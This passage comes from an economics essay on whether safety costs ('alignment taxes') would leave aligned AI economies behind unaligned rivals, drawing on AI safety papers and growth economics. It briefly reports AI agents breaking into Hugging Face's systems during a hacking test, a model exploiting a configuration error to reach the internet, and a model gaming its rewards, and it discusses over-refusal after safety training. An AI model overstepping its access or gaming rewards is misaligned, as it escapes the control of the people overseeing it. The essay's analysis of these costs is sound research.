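Imas first objected that if people have had enough of what capital can produce, the return on more capital falls, so rich people have less reason to invest and more reason to spend. He pointed out that the world has become far richer since 1820 and that extra consumption has kept people employed. Patel replied that investment used to need workers, so even a miser's savings ended up partly as wages, whereas robots could carry out future investment without workers.

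Trammell accepted part of Imas's point. If one robot can build a hundred robots in a year, the return measured in robots is enormous. But if the price of robots falls just as quickly, an owner who wants to buy ballet tickets gains little by investing. This makes the selection stronger, though, because that owner stops investing while the owner who wants robots continues. In Becker's model, too, a falling return drives out the less patient owners first. The return stops falling when it is just high enough to keep the most patient owner investing.

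Imas's other objections were about human nature. He said that titans of industry have historically built libraries and bought things because people accumulate wealth largely to win admiration, and that people eventually die. He granted that Patel's story would be "totally right" for someone who only wanted to accumulate wealth, but said that preferences do not usually work that way. When it became clear that Patel and Trammell needed only a few such people for their argument, he said he had no argument against that.

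Trammell answered that such people already exist, and that they have not taken over because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds an heir could not easily buy a share of the whole economy. If most of the future's most valuable companies did not exist yet, a fortune tied to today's companies would stagnate. Trammell also listed motives other than love of money for its own sake, such as competing for political or religious influence, or wanting to fill the universe with happy beings.

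Imas is right about human fortunes, which have seldom compounded for long. But death, careless heirs and the wish to enjoy the money dispersed those fortunes, and none of these applies to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. People who wanted to keep pace with it could set up trusts that reinvest as much as it does, but they would have to give up most of the consumption the money was meant to pay for. An efficiency penalty would force them to save even more than the AI.

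## Running costs, delays, slower research and lower saving

A trust that reinvests everything could make up for an efficiency penalty by saving more. How much more depends on what the penalty reduces, and different penalties reduce different things. A safety check may use computing power on every task, a developer may stop training a model for two weeks, or a rule may require a review before every new model.

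### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, sorted these costs into three kinds around the start of 2023 in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* had earlier made a similar split into performance, cost and date.

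Leike proposed measuring the performance tax in extra computation. If an aligned model can match the unaligned one only by writing two answers and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%. On the same computers it completes half as many tasks, so τ is 50%. In general, a tax of T corresponds to τ = T/(1 + T). (Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. It should be 30%, because the unaligned model also has to write one of the four.)

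Leike's own figures are now out of date. He guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built from. Most of that cost would not rise with the size of the model. Aligning GPT-3 had taken about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do it in three. One performance tax was negative, because people who compared answers preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. But Leike warned that the same methods would stop working once people struggled to judge a model's work.

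His categories describe what a developer gives up. For growth, it matters more whether the loss recurs and whether it reduces production, research or investment. A time-to-deployment tax causes a single delay if it applies once, but it slows research permanently if it applies to every new model. None of the three taxes includes the owners' consumption, which can also make them fall behind a rival that saves more.

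### Extra computation on every task

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that check users' messages to its Claude models and the models' answers, and block harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the first version raised computing costs by 23.7%, based on the text each classifier would have to process in 1,000 random exchanges from real Claude traffic. With that overhead, the same computers produce 19% fewer answers.

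A year later, the overhead was about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In the new system, a probe that needs little compute checks the internal states that Claude already produces while writing, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system uses a fortieth of the compute of a baseline in which one full classifier reads each answer together with the question. Refusals of harmless requests also fell. The first version had raised them by 0.38 percentage points, although Anthropic could not distinguish that rise from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real traffic.

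Under constant returns, this engineering would greatly help the aligned side. In the running example, if every industry had an overhead of 23.7%, the aligned side would have 6% of its rival's capital after a century, compared with 86% if the overhead were 1%.

Better hardware may cut such costs further. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a chip design on which a small safety model would return a verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than on a current Nvidia processor. These speeds are a vendor's estimates for a chip that nobody has made yet.

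Computing costs may understate the loss to a company that sells its AI. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people adopted those two, although he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

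### Accuracy lost in safety training

Safety training can also make a model less capable. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Tax* on s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason step by step. Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60% of 1,000 harmful questions. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests.

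Examples with long chains of reasoning cut harmful answers to 31% and accuracy to 56.3%. Examples with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model scored before it was trained to reason. If every correct answer is worth the same and wrong answers do no harm, τ is 11% for the long examples and 49% for the short ones.

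Huang and colleagues also trained two other models on the long examples, but tested their reasoning only on graduate-level science questions. One, from DeepSeek, lost one percentage point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. The other, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that training text does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself. The results in *ThinkSafe* (2026) are consistent with this. A small model trained on safety examples it had generated itself became safer than one trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and reasoned about equally well.

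A different remedy is to stop safety training from working against reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on safety and reasoning at once. At each step they calculate which change to the model would make it safer and which would make it reason better. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the average safety score from 65.8 to 94.3, and the average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 73.4 to 73.8.

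The gain in ability is too small to mean much. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer there raises the average by 0.67 points, more than the whole gain. The comparison with other methods is more informative, although Sun and colleagues were testing their own. Alpha-Align, a rival method, lowered ability the most, to 64.4, and reached a safety score of only 73.9, so a larger penalty did not bring more safety.

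These tests also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous. It refused 5% of them before safety training and 22% afterwards, or 48% when the training didn't include extra harmless prompts. For the largest model they trained, with 671 billion parameters, they report only one test of general ability, and its score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

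*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Sun and colleagues' results and InstructGPT's popularity with its users make it doubtful that the loss is inevitable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further ways to reduce it, such as freezing the parameters that reasoning depends on most. This tax looks like a technical problem that developers may well keep shrinking, unlike a penalty that comes from an AI's values.

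### Pauses in training

Nolan (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, revealed they had paused some training over the risk of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

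OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

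Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks for its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. In February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of one model's training because the model had begun to game its rewards.

Suppose a pause puts a whole economy two weeks behind an otherwise identical rival. If both grow at 10% a year, the paused economy's output is 0.4% lower than its rival's. If output doubles every year, it is 2.6% lower. In the constant-returns example, the 0.4% loss equals the loss from about three months of a 10% running cost. AI Impacts similarly considers slow but careful alignment methods better suited to a world that changes slowly.

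The actual delays may have been shorter than the pauses because much other work continued, including smaller-scale training at OpenAI. They may also have been longer, since putting a large run on hold can delay everything that depends on it. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules but doesn't estimate either.

If everyone is delayed equally, no one's share of output changes. The EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax credits Paul Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and finding ways to pay it, such as coordination. Anthropic's cheaper classifiers reduce the tax, and a joint pause is a way to pay it. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to pace development across the industry. Developers who joined would not fall behind one another, but they would all fall two weeks behind anyone who stayed out.

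### Reviews for every new model

A delay does far more damage if it recurs. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles a side's output and takes the rival 12 months to develop. A single extra month of safety review leaves the aligned side's output 5.6% below its rival's. If every generation needs that extra month, the aligned side is a generation behind after 13 years, with half its rival's output, and after 26 years it has a quarter.

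The damage grows if development speeds up but human review doesn't. A month of review adds 8% to the time for a generation that takes a year and doubles it for one that takes a month. An early sign of this problem appeared in spring 2026, when Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each one that its automated monitors flagged. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before it could enter another training run. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

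Only part of the freeze can be attributed to alignment, because some of the flagged environments contained broken tasks that any developer would want to fix. The new checks, however, apply to every later training run.

Monitoring can slow research too. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If this overhead applied to all research computing and the budget stayed the same, the aligned side would do 17% less research. If a 1% rise in research input raises discoveries by 0.5%, discoveries would fall by about 9%. With φ at 0.5, this would leave the aligned side's technology at 83% of its rival's in the long run.

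Leike described how penalties could build up between generations when AI does the alignment research. Suppose AI researchers with no performance tax would need computing power worth 1% of a new model's development cost to align it. With a 1,000% tax, they would need 11%, which a developer could afford. But if the new model has a 10,000% tax and does the alignment research for its successor, that work would take computing power worth 101% of the successor's development cost. Leike considered a tenfold or even hundredfold tax on alignment research acceptable in some cases, because an AI doing this work is not competing for customers. Even so, the tax must not rise much with each generation.

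### Consumption and reflection

The owners of an aligned AI want things such as hospitals and holidays for themselves. They may also want to spend years working out what the far future should contain. In growth models, all of this is consumption, because none of it builds machines.

Suppose the aligned side invests 22.5% of its output, 10% less than its rival's 25%, and consumes the difference. With constant returns, this has the same effect on capital as a 10% running cost. With diminishing returns, lower saving eventually leaves output 5% below the rival's, while the running cost leaves it 15% below because it also makes every existing machine less productive.

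A temporary period of reflection is more like a delay. If the aligned side invests 10% less for ten years and then matches its rival's investment rate, it ends the decade 14% behind under constant returns and stays there. Under diminishing returns, it ends the decade about 2% behind and then catches up.

Companies can also divert staff from investment. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer, so the loss was temporary. Some of the security work may have prevented larger losses.

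### Four penalties under three kinds of growth

The table compares the four forms of penalty, using a two-week delay and a 10% reduction for each of the others. Each side has its own workers and technology. For diminishing returns, the exponents are α = 1/3 and φ = 0.5, and capital does no research. The constant-returns column uses the AK economy, except for slower research, where technology follows Romer's model. The last column uses the hyperbolic example, in which the rival initially grows at 5% a year. There, the penalties other than the delay are assumed to lower the growth rate in proportion.

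| Penalty | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Lasting gap: output settles at 85% of rival's | Widening gap: 8.5% growth instead of 10% | Widening ever faster: 53% of rival's output once the rival has grown tenfold |
| One delay | Gap closes | Constant gap: 0.4% behind | Widening gap: 2% behind at tenfold, 16% at a hundredfold |
| Slower research | Lasting gap: output settles at 73% of rival's | Widening gap: technology grows 1.8% a year instead of 2% | Widening ever faster: 53% at tenfold |
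| Lower saving | Lasting gap: output settles at 95% of rival's | Widening gap: 8.5% growth instead of 10% | Widening ever faster: 53% at tenfold |

Under diminishing returns, each machine produces more when there are fewer of them. This limits the loss from a running cost and lets the aligned side catch up after a delay. Even two weeks without any output would leave its output only 0.1% lower. The gap from slower research stops growing because the side that is behind can improve its technology more easily. Lower saving has the smallest lasting effect, since the aligned side loses only the output of the machines it does not build.

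With constant returns, nothing offsets the loss of capital, so a running cost or lower saving slows growth permanently, and the gap left by a delay stays the same size. That gap is 0.6% instead of 0.4% if machines stand idle and wear out during the delay. Slower research also compounds, because in Romer's model being behind does not make progress easier.

When growth accelerates, a running cost, slower research or lower saving also leaves the aligned economy smaller, which slows its growth further. A delayed side reaches each level of output two weeks after its rival, but the gap in output widens as the rival's output doubles faster.

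The diminishing-returns column is too optimistic for owners in a shared market whose only income is from capital. For them, a running cost widens the gap even under diminishing returns.

Measuring a penalty is easier than placing it in the table. Huang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and Anthropic all compared models or systems on particular tasks at one date. None tested whether the penalty affects the building of chips, factories and robots, or the pace of research. A 1% overhead on answering customers' questions may have no effect on either, while a smaller overhead on chip design could compound. To test this, a developer could have two teams build successive generations of a model, one with the safeguards and one without, and compare how far each gets, but the second team would run the risks that the safeguards exist to prevent. OpenAI's 20% comes closest because it applies to research,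 but it measures computing power, not discoveries.

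## What past economies show about level and growth effects

Nobody has run aligned and unaligned AI side by side for long enough to see whether a penalty compounds. But differences in saving, research and weather also leave some countries producing or investing less than others, and economists have used the history of those countries to study whether such differences lower output once or keep slowing growth.

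*Economic Growth Models* (Lebre de Freitas, 2024) quotes Sachs and Warner's warning that a level effect can look like a growth effect for a long time. Few countries have good data for more than a few decades, so economists rarely wait to see whether a gap stops growing. Instead, they test other predictions on which growth models disagree, starting with whether higher saving raises only the level of income or also its long-run growth rate.

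### What income differences imply about the capital exponent

Under diminishing returns, economists can estimate the capital exponent from the link between saving and income. Mankiw and colleagues did this with data for 1960 to 1985. They tested how well a country's investment rate and the growth of its working-age population predicted its output per working-age person in 1985. Their largest sample had 98 countries and excluded oil producers, whose income comes mostly from selling an existing resource. A second sample of 75 also excluded very small countries and those with poor data, and a third contained 22 rich countries.

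In Mankiw and colleagues' 75-country sample, investment rates and population growth explained 59% of the variation in income. Both were related to income in the direction Solow predicted, but more strongly than his model implies. An investment rate 1% higher went with an income about 1.3% higher, whereas a capital share (α) of 1/3 implies 0.5%. The best-fitting α was 0.59, and when Mankiw and colleagues set it to 1/3, the model explained only 28% of the variation.

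Adding a measure of investment in skills, the percentage of the working-age population in secondary school, raised the explained share to 77% and gave exponents of 0.29 for physical capital and 0.30 for skills. The 98-country sample gave almost the same figures.

The two exponents, with standard errors of only 0.05 and 0.04, add up to 0.59, while constant returns would require them to add up to 1. If these estimates are right, a 10% efficiency penalty eventually lowers output by 23%, which is more than the 14.6% in the running example but still a level effect.

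The Solow model predicts only that each country approaches its own steady state, so poor countries need not grow faster than rich ones. In the two larger samples, countries that were poor in 1960 did not grow faster over the next 25 years, which seemed at first to support the AK model, in which poor countries have no tendency to catch up. Once Mankiw and colleagues allowed for differences in investment, schooling and population growth, poorer countries did grow faster. They closed 1.4% to 2% of the gap to their steady states each year, close to the 2% that the model with skills predicts.

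The regression assumes that a country's saving rate is unrelated to its technology. If good institutions raise both, the regression attributes some of technology's effect to capital and overestimates the capital exponent. Correcting this error would move the estimate further from constant returns. The result also depends on differences between rich and poor countries. Among the 22 rich countries, the model explained only about a quarter of the variation, and the exponent on physical capital was indistinguishable from zero.

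Bernanke and Gürkaynak (2001) drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. In *Is Growth Exogenous?*, they extended the same framework to test any model with a steady long-run growth path, and concluded in favour of models in which saving affects growth itself.

### Investment and growth over time

Comparisons over time avoid some of these problems, since a country's institutions change less from one decade to the next than they differ between countries. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) fits a straight line to the logarithm of American output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards, despite large changes in schooling, trade and government. If any of these changes permanently affected growth, their effects must have cancelled out.

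The averages are imprecise, however. Jones compares 1880–1929 with 1950–1987 and finds almost no change in growth, but his 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. The growth effect in the running AK example is 1.5 points a year, so an effect of that size could go undetected in a century of American data.

Jones therefore looked for variables that had changed a lot. In the AK model, an increase in the investment rate raises growth by A times that increase. If capital is worth three years of output, A is about 1/3, so raising the investment rate by three percentage points should raise annual growth by one percentage point. The table applies this calculation to Jones's figures for total investment in four countries and compares the results with his estimates of the trend in growth.

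| Country | Investment as % of output, 1950–54 | 1985–88 | Predicted change in growth (AK, A = 1/3) | Estimated trend in growth, 1950–88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18.4 | 23.7 | +1.8 points | −0.9 points a decade |
| Germany | 26.1 | 23.6 | −0.8 points | −1.5 points a decade |
| Japan | 16.1 | 29.6 | +4.5 points | −1.8 points a decade |
| United Kingdom | 12.1 | 18.8 | +2.2 points | none |

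Japan contradicts the AK model most sharply, but Japan, France and Germany were also rebuilding after the war, and their growth would have slowed anyway as they finished. Britain is a fairer test, although its trend is imprecise too. Jones puts more weight on investment in equipment, which earlier work had linked to growth more closely than investment in buildings. Equipment investment rose as a share of output by about three percentage points in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and by about six in Japan, while growth stayed flat or fell.

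Jones also estimated that a lasting rise in investment speeds up growth for at most eight to ten years. This calculation assumes the effect is temporary and measures only how long it lasts. He mentions a separate test that found no permanent effect, but does not report its details. One extra percentage point of investment eventually raised output by about 1.1%, which is plausible given that the Solow model predicts between 1.3% and 2%.

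The timing fits the Solow model less well. In the running example, an extra point of investment adds about 0.1 points to growth in the first year, and the gains continue for decades. Jones's basic estimate is 0.8 points in the first year and almost nothing after the sixth. Much of the first-year figure probably comes from booms, which raise investment and output together. He allowed for this by trying a range of smaller first-year effects, and the later effects still disappeared within eight years. But the Solow model's later gains are so small each year that they would be hard to detect, so a level effect may take longer than the eight to ten years he estimated.

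McGrattan (1998), in *A Defense of AK Growth Models*, objected that Jones had mistaken short-lived departures from a trend for the trend. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, she found that periods of high investment roughly coincided with periods of high growth, both in rich countries and in three Asian economies outside Jones's sample. Countries that invested more after the war also grew faster on average. She explained the exceptions with a broader AK model, in which government policy can change how much people work or how much capital the economy uses per unit of output, so investment and growth need not rise and fall together. She also noted that capital in these models includes skills and intangible assets, which statistics measure badly. Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli (2004) later found, in annual data for many countries, that a higher investment share predicts permanently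 faster growth.

The correlation may also arise because growth causes investment. A fast-growing economy has to invest more to keep its capital in proportion to its output. With the running example's depreciation and capital ratio, an economy growing at 2% a year needs to invest 25% of output, while one growing at 5% needs to invest 36%. If better technology made some countries grow quickly for decades, their investment would be high even if returns to capital diminished. Bond and his co-authors say that their result holds under different estimation methods, so reverse causation may not explain all of the correlation. Still, a long-run correlation is weaker evidence for constant returns than it first appears.

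### Five times as many researchers

The evidence is clearer for research. In Romer's model, growth is proportional to the amount of research. The United States employed fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s, so the model predicts that technology should have been improving about five times as fast by then. But Jones found no upward trend in American productivity growth. Japan's research workforce more than tripled between 1965 and 1987 while its productivity growth fell.

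Ideas cross borders, so Jones also considers several countries together. He finds the same result, because research staff rose in France, Germany, Japan and the United States. A steady decline in productivity from some other cause could have hidden the effect, but it would have had to grow exponentially to keep pace with the number of researchers.

Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts American growth per person at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994, a small rise compared with the increase in research. This is evidence that φ is below 1, which would mean that a research penalty lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

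### How easily machines have replaced workers

Growth and investment rates are indirect evidence on returns to capital. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital, is more direct evidence. If it is above 1, capital could sustain growth on its own while people still work.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole American economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejected the Cobb–Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1. The estimates differ mainly because researchers treat technical progress differently. Wages rise along with capital, so they have to decide how much of a shift towards machines was a response to wages and how much came from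 better machines.

Other work suggests that even this range may be too high. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. After correcting for the selective publication of larger estimates and for two choices of method, they arrived at 0.3. Chirinko and Mallick found that methods that don't filter out short-run changes give estimates that are too low, because firms need time to replace their equipment. But their own long-run estimate was still only 0.40.

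An efficiency penalty has nearly the same effect on long-run output whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 or 0.87. Suppose two closed economies start with a capital share of 1/3, and one of them takes a 10% efficiency penalty. Its output settles at 84.4% of the other's if the elasticity is 0.3 and at 85.3% if it is 0.87, compared with 85.4% under Cobb–Douglas.

Trammell and Patel use the same evidence to argue against the economist Thomas Piketty, who held that capital has replaced labour easily for centuries. They point out that capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, even though capital per worker has grown enormously. If the elasticity were above 1, accumulation alone should have pushed the share steadily upwards. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors have also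 concentrated on saving labour, which would be odd if labour were not the scarce input. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, for example, improving the robots by 1% would be worth ten times as much as improving the workers by 1%.

Their most general argument is that growth would not stay steady if capital could already sustain it by itself, because each improvement in technology would raise the growth rate permanently. For example, an AK economy with A at 0.3, a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5% grows at 2.5% a year. If A improves by 2% a year for a century, growth reaches about 49% a year. Growth in the leading economies has not accelerated like this.

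The argument does not depend on any estimate of the elasticity, and it is a better reply to McGrattan than the short post-war series. An AK model can match a century of steady growth only if A stays constant, so everything we usually call technical progress has to count as accumulated capital. That is possible on a broad enough definition of capital, but a penalty would then have to slow the accumulation of knowledge as much as that of machines.

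Piketty based his view on Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when they had unusually little capital relative to output, yet capital's share of income fell when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel suggest that heavy regulation at the time, or the treatment of housing in the statistics, may explain the fall. Albrecht (2026) criticizes their forecast but agrees with them about the past. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, he writes that as societies accumulated capital, the return on it fell fast enough to stop capital's share of income from exploding.

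### Heat as an efficiency penalty

Climate economists face the same question about temperature. Like an efficiency penalty, heat lowers the output from given resources, because it damages crops and slows workers.

In *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (2012), Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested for level and growth effects by relating each country's growth from 1950 to 2003 to its temperature in the same year and in earlier years. Suppose a hot year lowers output by 1%, and the next year is normal. If the heat damaged only that year's harvest, output returns to its old path, so growth is a point lower in the hot year and a point higher in the next. The effects of current and past temperature on growth then add up to zero. If growth returns to normal without a rebound, output stays 1% below its old path. A permanent rise in temperature would repeat that loss every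 year, which is a growth effect.

Dell and her co-authors found that a year one degree hotter than usual lowers growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points, and they found no clear effect in rich ones. The loss in poor countries did not reverse when the researchers included up to ten years of past temperatures.

This is more persistence than even the AK model produces. In the running AK example, a loss of output in one year lowers capital by only about 15% of that loss, because owners would have consumed most of the missing output or used it to replace worn-out machines. Output otherwise recovers when the temperature returns to normal. So heat must do more than reduce the savings available for investment. Dell and her co-authors report that it also lowers industrial output and increases political instability, which could damage a country for longer than a bad harvest would.

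Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, in *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production* (2015), studied 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. They found that growth peaks at an average annual temperature of about 13°C, so warming raises growth in colder countries and lowers it in hotter ones. Their main projection assumes that warming changes growth in every year that it lasts, and that countries never regain the lost output. On that assumption, unmitigated warming would lower average world income by about 23% by 2100, compared with a world without further warming.

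The choice between assuming a level effect and a growth effect matters more than the estimated size of the effect of heat. Suppose a poor country becomes one degree warmer and stays so for 80 years. With the 1.3-point effect that Dell and her co-authors estimated, its output is 1.3% lower in the first year under either assumption. After 80 years, a level effect still leaves the country 1.3% poorer than it would have been, while a growth effect leaves it about 65% poorer.

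Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow looked for an answer between these extremes in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (2024). They argue that countries' growth rates cannot diverge permanently because technology flows between them. A hot country can be much poorer than a cool one, but it still benefits from the same inventions. They also found that a temperature shock has large effects on output that persist for several years. Part of the reason is that other warm years tend to follow a hot one, so some of what looks like lasting damage from the first year is new damage.

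Their projected losses are three to five times larger than a level effect alone would imply, and two to four times smaller than a growth effect would imply. Applied to the 23% loss that Burke and his co-authors projected, these ratios give a loss of roughly 6% to 12%, compared with 1% to 4% if temperature had only a level effect. These conversions are rough because the studies use different data, but they show how little the historical record constrains a forecast for 2100 without a theory of what keeps countries' economies from diverging.

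### Labour and shared technology

All of this evidence comes from economies that needed people to run their machines and that learned from one another. Both conditions favour level effects. Two AI-run economies might meet neither condition, if robots replaced workers and the leading side kept its discoveries secret. The estimates of the elasticity and of the capital exponent therefore describe growth before full automation, and cannot rule out constant returns afterwards.

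The finding on research may hold up better under automation, because if new ideas become harder to find, they become harder for an AI to find too. American research staff grew by more than 4% a year between 1950 and the late 1980s, while output per person grew by about 1.9%. If output per person is a fair measure of technology, each 1% rise in research effort improved technology by about 0.5%. AI research on a fixed stock of computers would need an improvement of about 1% to sustain its own growth. But the 0.5% figure comes from human researchers, whose numbers grew far more slowly than the number of AI systems could.

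## Which kind of growth an AI-driven economy would have

Whether a 10% penalty compounds in an AI-driven economy depends on whether human labour stays a bottleneck, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much the economy can grow before land and energy run short. Researchers have recently begun to measure the first two in AI development.

### Writing code and shipping it

Software is a good place to look for early signs because programmers have adopted AI faster than most other workers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched their work with records of their AI use. Tools that complete a programmer's lines raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that write code in conversation, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

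Much less of this reached users. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the same developers started 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four app marketplaces rose moderately, while total usage did not rise. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This is far below 1, and capital might sustain growth by itself while people still work only if the elasticity is above 1.

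Broader counts of software are inconclusive. *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026) finds that people have created public software faster since coding agents arrived. GitHub now holds nearly two million instruction files for these agents. But some of the paper's totals include inactive accounts and abandoned projects, and they don't measure how much usable software the agents added.

A bottleneck of this kind also reduces the effect of an efficiency penalty on output. In the developers' figures, 1% more coding went with roughly 0.25% more releases. If that relation held, users of an aligned agent that wrote 10% less code would make only about 3% fewer releases. The bottleneck would no longer reduce this effect if agents also took over the testing, reviewing and publishing that people still do.

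### Will machines do all the work?

Trammell and Patel think the economy will eventually be fully automated, because replacing people becomes ever more profitable. If the economy keeps growing and workers keep some minimum share of income, wages rise without limit. A machine that can do a person's job then eventually pays for itself, whatever it costs to build. Their definition of full automation is also loose enough to let people keep working, provided every job has a machine-made alternative that customers accept as a reasonable substitute.

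They don't give a date, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The combined answers gave a 25% chance that machines could do all human work by 2058 and a 50% chance by just after 2100. The survey predates coding agents, so these dates may be too late.

In the interview with Patel and Alex Imas, Trammell pointed out that nobody has yet completely automated anything. A factory with no workers still uses machines that people helped make, from materials that people helped mine. If we count the labour at every stage, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics is about 50% and has been very stable.

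This figure is close to a direct test of Rebelo's condition for perpetual growth, which requires a core of capital goods that can be made without human labour, even indirectly. If everything used to build capital had an exponent of 0.5 on capital, a 10% penalty in that sector would leave the aligned side with 81% of its rival's capital in the long run, which is a level effect. The penalty would compound only if capital's share reached 100% for chips, robots, power plants and everything else needed to make more machines.

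The last stages of automation could take much longer than the first. In the model of data-driven automation by Farboodi and colleagues, industries with plenty of data can automate quickly and help one another improve, while other industries can't automate until useful data reaches them. Chip design might be in the first group and mining in the second. Someone who looked only at chip design would then conclude too early that growth no longer needed people.

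Imas, who directs research on the economics of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, gives a different reason why labour might stay valuable, which is that customers may want a person. For example, patients might pay more to hear a diagnosis from a human even if a machine could do nearly all of a doctor's job. He and his colleagues tested this preference with real money. Buyers valued a unique art print much more if a person rather than an AI had made it. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI version did not change. Imas concluded that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, but he said nobody has the data to say which jobs this preference would protect.

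Trammell accepts that AI could raise or lower capital's share of income. If people tire of machine-made goods faster than machines multiply, they will spend most of their money on services from other people. He expects new goods to prevent this. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that rich people would run out of uses for horses, yoghurt and tents and spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Patel's current example is the H100, an Nvidia chip for running AI. It costs more to rent now than three years ago, although newer chips are better and there is far more computing power, because smarter models have made computing more valuable.

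Even if Imas is right, the penalty may compound. Demand for human baristas affects what households buy, but it doesn't stop robots from building robots. In Rebelo's two-sector model, capital can diverge for centuries while consumer goods still need a fixed factor. The demand would help aligned owners by giving them wages that the penalty does not reduce. But Patel noted that money leaves the human economy whenever people buy machine-made goods, and that machines have no demand for human baristas. An unaligned AI would probably buy little from people either, so as its share of wealth grew, those wages would become a smaller part of total income.

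### How strong research feedback is

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors, provides the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It found that American research productivity halves every 13 years. The country must therefore double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of about 5% a year, to keep income per person growing steadily.

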